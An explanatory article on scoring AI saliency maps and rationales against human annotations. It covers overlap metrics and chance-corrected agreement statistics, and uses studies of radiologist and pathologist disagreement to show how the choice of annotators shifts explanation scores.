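# Validating explanations against human annotations when the annotators disagree

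## What does it mean to check an explanation against human annotations?

AI models that classify images or texts often come with an explanation, an output meant to show what the model relied on. Researchers commonly test such explanations by asking human experts to mark the relevant evidence in the same image or text, then scoring the explanation by how well it matches their marks, which serve as the reference. Experts often mark different things, so the score depends partly on which experts the researchers asked.

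Suppose a classifier flags a pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lung, on a chest X-ray. Its saliency map, a heat map that scores each pixel's influence on the prediction, is brightest near the upper edge of the fluid. Three radiologists then outline the effusion. The first outlines the dense fluid at the bottom. The second starts higher, at the faint upper edge, and stops short of the bottom, where the diaphragm casts its own shadow. The third draws a larger region that covers both. All three agree that the patient has an effusion, but it is unclear which outline the map should match.

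### What researchers compare with what

The reference for a saliency map is usually an outline or a box. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, had to use both, with boxes at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), pixel-level outlines at Stanford, and boxes agreed among five radiologists at two hospitals in Hanoi. The choice matters even when annotators agree, because a round lesion fills only about 79% of the tightest square around it, so a map that matched the lesion exactly would still not fill the box.

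In text, the counterpart is a rationale, the words that a person or a model marks as evidence for a label. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) collected seven datasets with human rationales, from film reviews to articles on clinical trials, so that researchers could score models' rationales against the human ones.

Other explanations name a visual pattern, such as a type of pigmentation in a skin lesion, and annotators mark whether each pattern is present in each image. Researchers compare written explanations with reasons that people wrote, usually by counting shared words and phrases. Some models can also name a location in the image. *Beyond Diagnosis*, a 2025 study of language models that accept images, laid a grid over chest X-rays and asked the models which cell contained the finding. It counted an answer as correct if at least half of the cell lay inside the radiologists'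 outline.

In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) sorted the evaluation methods in 362 publications into 41 groups. The methods in the largest group, which covers 119 publications, compare explanations with annotated or artificially constructed answers. The paper also notes that annotations have different origins. Some annotators had to justify a decision. In other cases, researchers reuse outlines or boxes that somebody drew for another purpose. An outline drawn to show where the fluid is does not necessarily show what convinced the annotator that there is fluid.

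### Plausibility and faithfulness

An explanation's plausibility is how well it matches what people consider the right evidence, and it is easily confused with faithfulness, which is how accurately the explanation reports what the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility slightly more broadly, as how convincing the explanation is to humans, and note that an explanation can have either property without the other.

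Comparing an explanation with human annotations directly measures its plausibility, because the annotations record only human opinion about the evidence. For *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) told radiologists which findings each X-ray contained and asked them to outline where each one appeared. These reference outlines didn't depend on any model, so a score against them measures how closely an explanation matches human judgement. Testing faithfulness requires experiments on the model itself, such as deleting the words an explanation highlights and seeing whether the prediction changes.

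### From a heat map to a score

A saliency map has a value at every pixel, so to compare it with an outlined region, the researcher has to pick a threshold and keep only the pixels above it. Saporta and colleagues used Otsu's method, which picks the threshold using only the map itself. It chooses the value that best separates bright pixels from dark ones, by maximising the variance between the two groups. Researchers can instead tune the threshold on annotated images, as *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) does with a separate value for each finding. Saporta and colleagues tried both methods and got similar results.

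With two regions in hand, one can count pixels. Let TP be the pixels that both the explanation and the reference mark, FP those that only the explanation marks, and FN those that only the reference marks. Then:

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

Dice = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

IoU stands for "intersection over union", the shared area divided by the total area that either region covers. IoU and Dice both run from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical regions. Dice is the same quantity as the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision, TP / (TP + FP), and recall, TP / (TP + FN). Medical imaging papers tend to call it Dice, and language papers F1. IoU can be converted to Dice and back, since Dice = 2 IoU / (1 + IoU), but *Towards a Guideline for Evaluation Metrics in Medical Image Segmentation* (2022) notes that IoU falls further when a region is too large or too small. The two measures always rank explanations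 the same way on a single case, but their averages over several cases may not. For example, two cases with an IoU of 0.5 each have the same mean IoU as two cases with 0.1 and 0.9, but the mean Dice is 0.67 for the first pair and 0.56 for the second.

The hit rate avoids the threshold altogether. The researcher finds the single strongest point of the map and checks whether it falls inside the reference region:

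hit rate = cases with the strongest point inside / all cases

Scoring only the map's strongest point ignores the extent of the finding and can contradict IoU. Saporta and colleagues show an effusion where the map and reference barely overlap (IoU 0.078), but the strongest point is a hit. In their example of a widened space between the lungs, the IoU is 0.682 and the point is a miss. Large targets are also easier to hit. One network tested by Chapagai and colleagues had a hit rate of 0.964 for enlarged hearts at the NIH and 0.053 for pleural thickening in Hanoi. Pleural thickening is typically a thin strip along the chest wall.

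A fourth measure uses the whole graded map. Lower the threshold step by step from the highest value to the lowest, calculate precision and recall at each step, plot one against the other and take the area under the curve. In the usual stepwise form,

area = Σ (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁) × Pₖ

where Pₖ and Rₖ are precision and recall once the k highest-scoring pixels are in. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, chose this area because lesions are small. Neither precision nor recall gives credit for the thousands of background pixels that a map correctly leaves dark, which would flatter almost any map. DeYoung and colleagues do the same with words instead of pixels.

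A toy version of the effusion shows how the measures behave. Suppose the relevant strip of the X-ray has only ten cells, numbered from top to bottom, with these heat values:

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.00 |

Radiologist A outlines cells 5 to 8, B outlines 3 to 6, and C outlines 2 to 8. Otsu's method splits these values between 0.4 and 0.6, so a threshold of 0.5 gives the same result and keeps cells 4, 5 and 6. The kept cells and A's outline share two cells and together cover five, so IoU is 2/5 = 0.40 and Dice is 4/7 = 0.57. The precision-recall area against B depends on the ranking of cells from hottest to coolest, which starts 4, 5, 6, 7, 3. Precision is 1, 1, 1 and 4/5 at the ranks where B's cells appear, and the area is the mean of these values,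 0.95.

| Reference | IoU, threshold 0.5 | Dice, threshold 0.5 | Strongest point | IoU, threshold 0.35 | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (cells 5–8) | 0.40 | 0.57 | miss | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| B (cells 3–6) | 0.75 | 0.86 | hit | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| C (cells 2–8) | 0.43 | 0.60 | hit | 0.57 | 0.98 |

The same map thus gets an IoU from 0.40 to 0.75, depending on the radiologist. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 adds cell 7 and eliminates B's lead. C looks like a poor match by IoU but an excellent one by area, partly because C's outline is large. A random ordering of the ten cells would average an area of 0.76 against C, compared with 0.53 against A or B. Tuning the threshold doesn't remove the dependence on the annotator, because the best cut keeps six cells with A's outlines, five with B's and eight with C's. A tuned threshold therefore partly reflects the annotator's own style.

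Real maps are also limited by their resolution. The Grad-CAM method, which Chapagai and colleagues used, weights the channels of a late layer of the network by their effect on the class score, adds them up and keeps the positive part. In one of their networks, that layer has 10 by 10 cells for an image of 320 by 320 pixels. Each value therefore starts out as a block 32 pixels wide, and enlarging the map smooths it without adding detail. Such a map cannot show a thin outline, regardless of which parts of the image the model used.

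Language researchers face the same choice of threshold. In *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) trained a small regression model to predict what percentage of the words to keep. They report two F1 scores that are easy to confuse. Token F1 is Dice computed over words. IoU F1 counts whole passages, and treats a human passage as found if the model marks one that overlaps it with an IoU above 0.5. On film reviews, their method scored 0.473 on token F1 and 0.163 on IoU F1.

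### Why annotators disagree

Researchers classify the causes of disagreement in several ways and use the same terms differently. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), for instance, uses "ambiguity" to mean that the instructions leave the answer open, while many other authors use the word for an unclear image or sentence. Separating four causes helps when scoring explanations, because adding annotators affects each one differently.

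Slips are mistakes that the annotator would correct on a second look, such as outlining the wrong lung or skipping a sentence. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) classifies disagreement from inattention and fatigue as random, and disagreement from stable biases or an unclear codebook as systematic. Adding annotators can average out random slips. If each of three radiologists independently picks the wrong lung in 5% of cases, a majority vote is wrong in about 0.7%.

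Truly ambiguous cases do not contain enough information to settle the answer. Abhishek, Kawahara and Hamarneh (2025), in *What Can We Learn from Inter-Annotator Variability in Skin Lesion Segmentation?*, give good evidence that some disagreement comes from the image rather than the annotators. They trained a model to predict from the image alone how well annotators' outlines would agree, measured in Dice, and its predictions were off by 0.108 on average. Adding annotators cannot resolve an ambiguous case, but it can measure the split more precisely. If 60% of all radiologists would include a faint band, the estimate of that share has a standard error of 28 percentage points with a sample of three radiologists and 5 points with a sample of a hundred.

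A third cause is that annotators apply different criteria, because of their training or their instructions. In the film reviews, for example, the original annotators did not have to mark all the evidence, and their rationales cover 7.2% of the words on average. DeYoung and colleagues later asked for all of it, and those rationales cover 31.4%. In a review with these shares, the IoU between two competent annotators would be only 7.2/31.4, or 0.23, even if the full rationale contained every word of the sparse one. Averaging does not fix this, because a majority vote reflects the criterion of whichever group has more members on the panel, and recruiting more people from the same group strengthens that group's majority.

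Finally, drawing habits can make annotators' outlines differ even when everyone agrees about the finding. *A Multi-Annotator Study of Segmentation Noise and Uncertainty in Turbid Underwater Images* (2026) cites medical work in which annotators agreed that an object was there but varied substantially in where they put its border. Some people draw looser outlines than others, and the software tool also affects the outline. These differences lower IoU more for small objects. If one annotator draws a single pixel further out on every side, the IoU between the two outlines is 0.96 for a square of 100 by 100 pixels but 0.69 for one of 10 by 10.

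Whether habits average out depends on whether annotators share them. One can write the position of a border drawn by annotator j as

position = true border + shared habit + habit of j + slip

Averaging over n independent annotators shrinks the last two terms roughly in proportion to 1/√n but does not reduce the shared habit. If individual variation is 4 millimetres and everyone draws the border 3 millimetres too far out, averaging four annotators reduces the variation to 2 millimetres and averaging sixteen reduces it to 1, but the border stays 3 millimetres off. Asking one annotator to repeat the work removes even less error, because that person's own habit also remains. *Interpretable Probabilistic Medical Image Segmentation via Gaussian Process* (2026) models each annotator's bias and random variability separately, partly to help researchers on a fixed budget decide which of the two to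 reduce.

*Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026) points out that an agreement statistic does not separate the causes of disagreement, even when it subtracts the agreement expected by chance. It is more direct to ask the annotators, as was done for *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic online comments, where they reviewed and sorted their own disagreements. Depending on the question, they had first given identical answers for 34% to 82% of comments. After they corrected errors and set aside differences where both answers were equally right, the figure was at least 72% for every question, and most of the remaining disagreements came from different readings of the comment. These are judgements about text, and the proportions could well be different for outlines on a scan.

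## How much do radiologists and pathologists disagree about diagnosis, location and reasons?

Much of the evidence on disagreement among doctors concerns their diagnoses, rather than the places they point to or the reasons they give. Doctors agree less when the possible answers are finer. But agreement does not always fall from diagnosis to location to reasons, because doctors sometimes agree more on a visible sign than on the diagnosis they base on it.

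### Diagnosis

In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) asked 115 US pathologists to diagnose breast biopsies from glass slides. Each pathologist read one of four sets of 60 cases, with one slide per case, for a total of 6,900 readings. Three internationally recognised specialists had already read all 240 cases separately and then discussed the ones they disagreed on. The participants matched the specialists' consensus diagnoses in 75.3% of readings.

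| Consensus diagnosis | Cases | Participants' readings that matched | Specialists' first readings that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 72 | 87% | 91% |
| Atypia | 72 | 48% | 80% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ | 73 | 84% | 97% |
| Invasive cancer | 23 | 96% | 97% |

Atypia means abnormal cells that are not cancer but raise the risk of it, and ductal carcinoma in situ is cancer that has not spread beyond the milk ducts. For slides the specialists had diagnosed as atypia, pathologists gave a milder diagnosis in 35% of readings and a more serious one in 17%. On one such slide, 9 of 27 pathologists saw benign tissue, 13 saw atypia and 5 saw carcinoma in situ.

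The three specialists also disagreed with each other, giving the same diagnosis in only 180 of the 240 cases (75%) before their discussion. Their individual first readings matched the final reference 90.3% of the time, but this comparison favours them because they wrote the reference. Elmore and colleagues also note that no evidence shows the specialists' diagnoses predict patients' outcomes better than the participants' do. The participants' 75.3% therefore measures agreement with a particular panel, and their remaining readings are not all mistakes.

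The overall figure also depends on the mix of cases. Atypia accounts for 4% to 10% of breast biopsies in practice but made up 30% of this test, because the researchers wanted precise estimates for the difficult diagnoses. If 65% of cases had been benign, 7% atypia, 5% carcinoma in situ and 23% invasive, and agreement on each diagnosis had stayed the same, overall agreement would have been 86%. The pathologists also had only one slide per case and could not order extra stains or ask a colleague, as they might have done at work.

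Pathologists also disagree more about early melanomas. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma* (Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues, 2025), eight specialists with a median of 34 years' experience reviewed 792 suspicious lesions from German hospitals. All eight agreed on 53.5% of the lesions, and at least five agreed on 90.9%. They were unanimous on only 10 of the 73 melanomas that had not yet invaded deeper tissue. They failed to reach a majority on 34 of the 103 invasive melanomas up to 1 millimetre thick, compared with 3 of the 96 thicker ones.

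When there was no majority, the most experienced specialist decided. That specialist also diagnosed invasive melanoma more often than anyone else on the panel, and 37 of the 72 lesions without a majority were labelled invasive melanoma. The reference diagnoses for these lesions therefore partly reflect one pathologist's threshold for calling a lesion invasive.

Unanimity becomes less likely with every extra reader, so the lower figure for skin (53.5%) than for breast tissue (75%) in the two studies doesn't show that specialists agree less about skin. If each reader independently gave the usual answer in 92.5% of cases, three readers would be unanimous in 79% of cases and eight readers in 54%.

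Easy cases can also hide disagreement. In *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026) analysed 401,682 mammograms from the English breast screening programme. Two readers had independently decided whether to recall each woman for further tests. They agreed on 93.6% of women at their first screening and 97.2% at later ones, but mostly because neither reader wanted a recall. At first screenings, at least one reader wanted to recall 10,721 women, and both wanted to recall 5,179 of them, or 48%. This percentage is calculated in the same way as IoU, with women in place of pixels. Among women who had cancer by the next screening, it is 84%, so most of the disputed recalls concerned women without cancer.

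This matters for explanations because researchers usually compare outlines only in images with a finding, which excludes the thousands of normal mammograms that raise the agreement rate.

Agreement can be very high when the question is clear and the readers have similar training. In *Towards a New Standard*, a 2025 study of a microscope for checking tissue during breast cancer surgery, two pathologists agreed in 97.3% of 146 evaluations on whether tumour was present. Their kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.94. Their kappa was only 0.36 for whether the image contained artefacts.

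However, readers with similar training do not necessarily represent other radiologists. *Interobserver Variability in Lung-RADS Categorization Between Tertiary and Non-Tertiary Hospitals* (2026) examined agreement on Lung-RADS, which sorts lung screening scans by how suspicious they look. Readings from a specialist hospital agreed closely with those of a chest radiologist (kappa 0.82), but readings from non-specialist hospitals agreed much less with either of them (kappa about 0.3). A researcher who recruited annotators only from the specialist hospital would see little disagreement and could not tell how an explanation would score against other radiologists.

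The choice of labels also matters. In *Inter- and Intra-Observer Agreement When Using a Diagnostic Labeling Scheme* (Li, Pehrson and colleagues, 2022), six radiologists with one to sixteen years' experience labeled findings on 100 chest X-rays, then repeated the task at least three weeks later. One measure was positive agreement, which for two readers is the Dice score calculated over X-rays instead of pixels. It ignores X-rays on which neither reader used the label.

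| Label | Positive agreement, six readers | Kappa, six readers |
|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Blunted costophrenic angle (a rounded-off corner at the base of the lung) | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Infection | 0.11 | 0.67 |

Li and colleagues conclude that simple, descriptive labels produce more agreement than interpretive ones. A radiologist can see fluid around the lung, but needs to know more about the patient to tell whether a shadow is an infection. The positive agreement for effusion and infection fits this conclusion well, but kappa does not. It is slightly higher for infection, where the readers agreed on the many X-rays on which none of them used the label. The conclusion also doesn't hold for every descriptive label, since "blunted angle" purely describes the image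 and had a positive agreement of only 0.25.

Experience explains part of the pattern. The two novices used "infection" on no more than two X-rays each, while the two most experienced radiologists used it on 13 and 30. On one X-ray, a novice labelled a patch "decreased translucency", a radiologist with intermediate experience called it an "infiltrate", and an experienced one called it an "infection". These labels are compatible, because the labelling scheme treats an infection as a type of infiltrate and an infiltrate as a type of decreased translucency. When the researchers merged all the labels under "decreased translucency" into that one category, positive agreement rose to 0.84, partly because the broad category applies to most of the X-rays. But the two most experienced radiologists also disagreed about infections, with a positive agreement of 0.14, which means that they both used the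 label on only about three X-rays.

The second reading measured intra-observer agreement, or how consistently each radiologist gave the same answer both times. For the broad category of infiltrates, the lowest value was 0.26 on a version of kappa that converts directly into a percentage. This means the radiologist gave the same answer on 63 of the 100 X-rays. Some of the disagreement between radiologists therefore comes from each radiologist's own inconsistency, and would remain even if they all used the same criteria.

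### Location

The radiologists in the X-ray study also drew boxes around the findings, but Li and colleagues did not compare the positions. Better evidence on location comes from LIDC-IDRI, a public database of 1,018 chest CT scans made for developing software that detects lung nodules, which are small, often rounded spots that may be cancer. Four radiologists read each scan in two phases (Armato, McLennan and colleagues, 2011, *The Lung Image Database Consortium (LIDC) and Image Database Resource Initiative (IDRI)*).

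In the first phase, each radiologist worked alone and marked every lesion as a nodule of at least 3 millimetres, a smaller nodule or something else. They outlined the larger nodules on every slice of the scan and marked only the centre of other lesions. In the second phase, each radiologist saw the other three's marks, without names, and could keep, change, delete or add to their own marks, but the four did not have to reach a consensus.

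After both phases, at least one radiologist had marked a nodule of at least 3 millimetres at 2,669 lesions, and all four had done so at 928, or 35%. This figure understates how often they agreed on location, because it excludes lesions where all four saw a nodule but disagreed about whether it reached 3 millimetres. The published counts imply that there were 622 of these, so all four saw a nodule of some size at 1,550 lesions, or 58%.

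Differences in criteria probably explain part of the remaining disagreement. The organisers did not define "nodule", because they doubted that a verbal definition could capture it, and left each radiologist to judge. A radiologist who did not mark a lesion as a nodule may have seen it and thought it was a scar.

On the other hand, the 35% comes from radiologists who had already seen one another's marks. As a further quality check, the organisers looked for lesions that three radiologists had marked as larger nodules and the fourth had not marked at all. They referred these back to the fourth radiologist, who could correct or confirm the omission. The database holds only the final marks, so its users cannot tell how much the radiologists disagreed at first.

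In an earlier study of the first 30 scans, *The Lung Image Database Consortium (LIDC)*, Armato, McNitt-Gray and colleagues (2007) compared the marks that radiologists made before and after they saw their colleagues' work.

| Radiologists who marked the lesion as a larger nodule | Before seeing colleagues' marks | After |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 24 (33.8%) | 27 (45.8%) |
| Three | 3 | 3 |
| Two | 15 | 12 |
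| One | 29 | 17 |
| Total lesions | 71 | 59 |

Four-way agreement rose from 33.8% to 45.8%, but the number of unanimous nodules increased by only three, to 27. Most of the rise came from a smaller total, because radiologists withdrew marks that nobody else had made. If the total had stayed at 71, four-way agreement would have been 38%.

Across lesions of all kinds, radiologists added a mark 350 times where they had made none before, and removed one 75 times. The researchers note that it is impossible to know whether a radiologist who added a mark had overlooked the lesion or had seen and dismissed it. For 29 lesions that only one radiologist had marked at first, that radiologist removed the mark after seeing that nobody else had made one, while at least one colleague added a mark after seeing the original.

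Showing radiologists their colleagues' marks is a good way to catch slips, but the final marks are no longer independent. If four radiologists agree after the second phase, some may have followed the others. A saliency map that matches their marks may therefore match fewer than four independent opinions.

These counts show whether radiologists chose the same lesion, but not whether their outlines coincide. In a separate study, the organisers found that outlines varied substantially more between radiologists than between the software tools used to draw them. Researchers who use the outlines can also introduce error by treating the line as part of the nodule, because the radiologists had to draw it just outside. In an average scan from the database, a nodule 5 millimetres wide is about seven pixels across, so including the line would lower the IoU with the intended region to about 0.6.

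### Reasons

Researchers have to ask experts for their reasons separately to find out whether they agree on them. Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and Mehrtens (2025) did this in *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer*. The Gleason system grades prostate cancer by how far the tissue has lost its normal gland structure, from pattern 3, where glands are still recognisable, to pattern 5, where almost none remain. Their model, GleasonXAI, outlines areas of tissue and names the feature that justifies the grade, such as "poorly formed glands".

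Fifty-four pathologists from ten countries contributed, and 47 of them annotated the features that served as reasons. Three pathologists independently examined each of 1,015 images of small tissue samples, outlined areas and chose a detailed reason for each area from a fixed list. Each detailed reason belongs to a broader reason, which in turn belongs to one Gleason pattern, so researchers can use the same annotations to measure agreement at three levels of detail.

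Agreement on whether an image contained a feature varied widely by feature. The mean kappa was 0.61 for individual glands and 0.50 for poorly formed glands, but only 0.18 for compressed glands and 0.15 for single cells. Agreement also depended on which three pathologists were in the group. For comedonecrosis, which is dead tissue inside a nest of tumour cells, kappa ranged from −0.05 (slightly worse than chance) in one group to 0.85 in another. For the Gleason patterns themselves, it ranged from 0.23 to 1.00.

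Mittmann and colleagues also measured agreement on where the features were. They excluded the background and calculated how often at least two of the three pathologists gave a pixel the same label.

| Level of detail | All three agree | Only two agree | Pixels with a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gleason pattern | 61.3% | 36.2% | 97.5% |
| Broader reason | 45.4% | 41.1% | 86.4% |
| Detailed reason | 30.0% | 37.8% | 67.8% |

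The structure of the list guarantees some of this fall in agreement, so the fall is weaker evidence than it looks that experts agree less on reasons than on the diagnosis. Two pathologists who choose the same detailed reason must also agree on the broader reason and the pattern, so agreement can never increase with more detail. Agreement by chance also falls as the list gets longer. If three people chose at random from equally likely labels, at least two would match 62.5% of the time with four labels, but only 28% of the time with ten.

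The pathologists had also seen a Gleason grade for each image before they started. A single pathologist had assigned some of these grades, and the researchers had produced the others by merging several pathologists' grades with STAPLE, a statistical algorithm. The annotators could depart from the grade, but it gave all three the same starting point and probably raised their agreement on the pattern. It may also have raised their agreement on reasons, by drawing attention to the part of the list for that grade. No group worked without the grade, so the size of either effect is unknown.

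The pathologists disagreed most about the rarest features. For comedonecrosis, single cells, compressed glands and glomeruloid glands (which resemble the filtering tufts of the kidney), 88% to 95% of the pixels given each label got it from only one of the three pathologists. The pathologists often marked the same place but named it differently. At 55% of the pixels marked as comedonecrosis, at least one annotator had chosen "solid groups of tumour cells". In such cases, a saliency map could highlight the right place without showing which reason it supports.

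A majority vote would remove most of these rare labels, so Mittmann and colleagues trained models on soft labels, which keep each pathologist's choice. If two pathologists mark a pixel as poorly formed glands and one marks it as cribriform (sieve-like) glands, the model learns to give those labels probabilities of two thirds and one third. A majority vote would label the pixel only as poorly formed glands. If all three pathologists chose different labels, there would be no majority and the researchers would have to leave the pixel out, as happened with 13.6% of pixels at the level of broader reasons.

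The soft-label models learned the broader reasons, and their predictions were then converted into Gleason patterns. They reached a Dice score of 0.713 on the patterns, compared with 0.691 for conventional models trained on the patterns directly, so learning the reasons did not make the grading worse. Soft labels helped most when the comparison gave each pattern equal weight and the models were trained with cross-entropy, a common training objective. In that comparison, models trained on soft labels for the reasons scored 0.625, and those trained on majority votes scored 0.168.

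Soft labels made little difference when the researchers trained models on the Gleason patterns themselves, where almost every pixel has a majority label. This supports the idea that soft labels helped by preserving real disagreement about reasons. Even with soft labels, GleasonXAI did poorly on the rarest features. It gave comedonecrosis some probability but never ranked it first, even though pathologists need to look for it when they assess a patient's risk.

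### Does agreement fall at each step?

Comparing a kappa from one study with a percentage from another cannot show whether readers disagree more about diagnoses or about the signs behind them, because the images, the readers and the difficulty of the questions all differ. Comparing the same readers' agreement on both is more informative.

*Diagnostic performance of chest radiography for pediatric tuberculosis* (2025) allows this comparison for two groups of children, one from a setting where tuberculosis is common and one from a setting where it is rare. The values below are intraclass correlations, which, like kappa, are 1 when readers agree perfectly and close to 0 when their answers are unrelated.

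| What the readers judged | Tuberculosis common (218 cases) | Tuberculosis rare (674 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray suggests tuberculosis | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Alveolar opacity (a white patch where air should be) | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Uncomplicated pleural effusion | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Enlarged lymph nodes | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Cavities | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Interstitial opacity (fine shadows in the lung's supporting tissue) | 0.00 | 0.11 |

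The readers in this study agreed about twice as well on white patches and fluid as on the diagnosis. To reach the diagnosis, they had to weigh several signs, including enlarged lymph nodes, on which they agreed even less. A reference made of outlined fluid would therefore be fairly consistent, but one made of outlined lymph nodes would not, even for the same disease on the same X-rays.

Lung CT shows a similar spread. In *Visual discrimination of screen-detected persistent from transient subsolid nodules* (2018), pairs of readers agreed on the type of nodule, which is a description rather than a diagnosis, in 81% of cases on average. Among the finer features, they agreed more often on whether the nodule pulled on the lining of the lung (89%) and less often on its margin (64%). Agreement fell to 47% when they had to specify the kind of well-defined margin. These are raw percentages, so the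 high values may partly reflect agreement that a feature was absent, as it is in most nodules.

Readers can also agree closely on almost every feature. In *Density homogeneity as a crucial CT indicator*, a 2026 study of solid lung nodules under a centimetre wide, radiologists judged features such as a spiky edge, calcification and whether the nodule was equally dense throughout, and kappa was between 0.77 and 1.00 for every feature. They were describing nodules that somebody had already found and had a set list of features to assess, which removes two sources of disagreement. The three radiologists still differed on density in 179 cases, which they settled by consensus.

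Pathologists disagree about both the diagnosis and the reasons for it when they grade oral epithelial dysplasia, a disorder of the mouth lining that can turn into cancer. They grade it by looking for abnormal cells and disorganised layers. *Pattern-Anchored Diagnosis of Oral Epithelial Dysplasia*, a 2026 position paper, cites meta-analyses in which kappa for the grade is between 0.22 and 0.31. Joint training raises agreement, but it falls again when pathologists go back to working alone. *Independent Multicentre Validation of the 'Six‐Point' Model for Malignant Transformation Risk* (2025) reports kappas of 0.21 to 0.50 for six individual features of the disorder, which is no worse than for the grade.

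Agreement on the same feature also varies between studies. In the 2025 study, all the pathologists agreed on whether cells had lost their cohesion in 47% of cases, with a kappa of 0.34. In an earlier study of the same feature, the figures were 73% and 0.58. Researchers who score an explanation against marked features therefore need to measure agreement among their own annotators, because a published figure from another panel could be far too high or too low.

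Some disagreements do not fit neatly under diagnosis, location or reasons. Pathologists report perineural invasion, the growth of cancer around nerves, because it affects a patient's outlook. *Perineural invasion in solid tumors*, a 2026 review, describes four experienced specialists who examined prostate biopsies and reached a mean kappa of 0.73. Sometimes a pathologist mistook muscle or connective tissue for a nerve, and sometimes it was unclear how close to the nerve the tumour had to be. An outline would record the disputed spot in both cases, but only a written reason would show whether the pathologists disagreed about what the tissue was or how close the tumour had to be.

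## Which statistic should measure the disagreement?

Researchers report agreement between doctors as percentages, kappas, Dice scores or intraclass correlations, and the same annotators can look consistent on one measure and inconsistent on another. These differences are largest when a finding is rare or small, as it often is when annotators mark evidence in an image.

### Correcting for chance

The simplest measure is observed agreement, the share of cases to which two annotators give the same answer. But people who guess also agree sometimes. Two annotators who each toss a coin for every image will agree on about half of them. In 1960 Jacob Cohen proposed kappa to correct for this. Let pₒ be the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. The annotators beat chance by pₒ − pₑ, and the most they could have beaten it by is 1 − pₑ. Kappa is the fraction of that possible improvement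 they achieved:

kappa = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

To calculate pₑ, Cohen assumed that each annotator answers at random but keeps their own rate of saying yes. If annotator A says yes to a share a of the cases and annotator B to a share b, they both say yes by chance in a × b of the cases and both say no in (1 − a) × (1 − b), so pₑ is the sum of these two shares.

*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives an example in which two obstetricians classify 20 recordings of fetal heart rate. Both call 6 abnormal, both call 11 normal, and they disagree on 3, so the observed agreement, pₒ, is 0.85. One calls 30% abnormal and the other 45%, so the agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.52, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.69. This means the obstetricians disagree 31% as often as they would by chance, which can be an easier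 way to read kappa.

Other statistics calculate chance agreement differently. Scott's pi assumes that both annotators say yes at the same average rate, which gives 0.68 here. A third version assumes that each annotator is equally likely to say yes or no by chance, so pₑ is always 0.5 and kappa becomes 2pₒ − 1, or 0.70. The choice matters little in this example, but it matters a great deal when one answer is rare.

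Fleiss' kappa handles more than two annotators by averaging over all pairs. Vanbelle and colleagues point out that it extends Scott's pi, rather than Cohen's kappa as many guides say, because it assumes that all annotators say yes at the same rate. The average can also hide one unusual annotator. In their example with five obstetricians, Fleiss' kappa is 0.44, but it rises to 0.74 without the one who calls 60% of the recordings abnormal.

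Weighted kappa penalizes small disagreements on an ordered scale less than large ones. Ordinary kappa counts a disagreement between Gleason patterns 3 and 4 as heavily as one between 3 and 5. With linear weights the smaller disagreement counts half as much, and with quadratic weights a quarter as much. A weighted kappa is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers report the weights.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

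alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Alpha works for categories, ranks and numbers because the researcher chooses how to measure the distance between two answers. It also allows for missing answers, which helps when each radiologist has read only some of the images. For two annotators and unordered categories, the formula for alpha that Vanbelle and colleagues give is Scott's pi with a small correction for sample size, although *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) equates alpha with Cohen's kappa in this case. Alpha and kappa differ noticeably when the two annotators say yes at very different rates.

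The intraclass correlation suits measurements, such as the width of a nodule. It estimates how much of the variation in the ratings comes from real differences between cases rather than from the annotators or random error. It has several versions, and Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, warn that nobody can interpret the result without knowing which one the researchers used. If one radiologist measures every nodule as 2 millimetres wider than a colleague does, a version for consistency gives 1, while a version for absolute agreement gives less. Versions also differ in whether they describe the reliability of a single annotator's ratings or of the average of several annotators' ratings, which is more reliable.

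For yes-or-no answers on more than about 20 cases, kappa nearly equals an intraclass correlation. It can therefore also measure reliability, meaning how well the ratings distinguish between cases. Calculating a ceiling on explanation scores starts from this reliability.

### When most of the image is empty

Suppose two annotators mark whether each of 100 patches of a scan contains a finding. In the table below, they disagree on eight patches, and each says yes to four of those.

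| | Rare finding | Common finding |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 2 | 46 |
| Only one says yes | 8 | 8 |
| Both say no | 90 | 46 |
| Observed agreement | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Dice | 0.33 | 0.92 |

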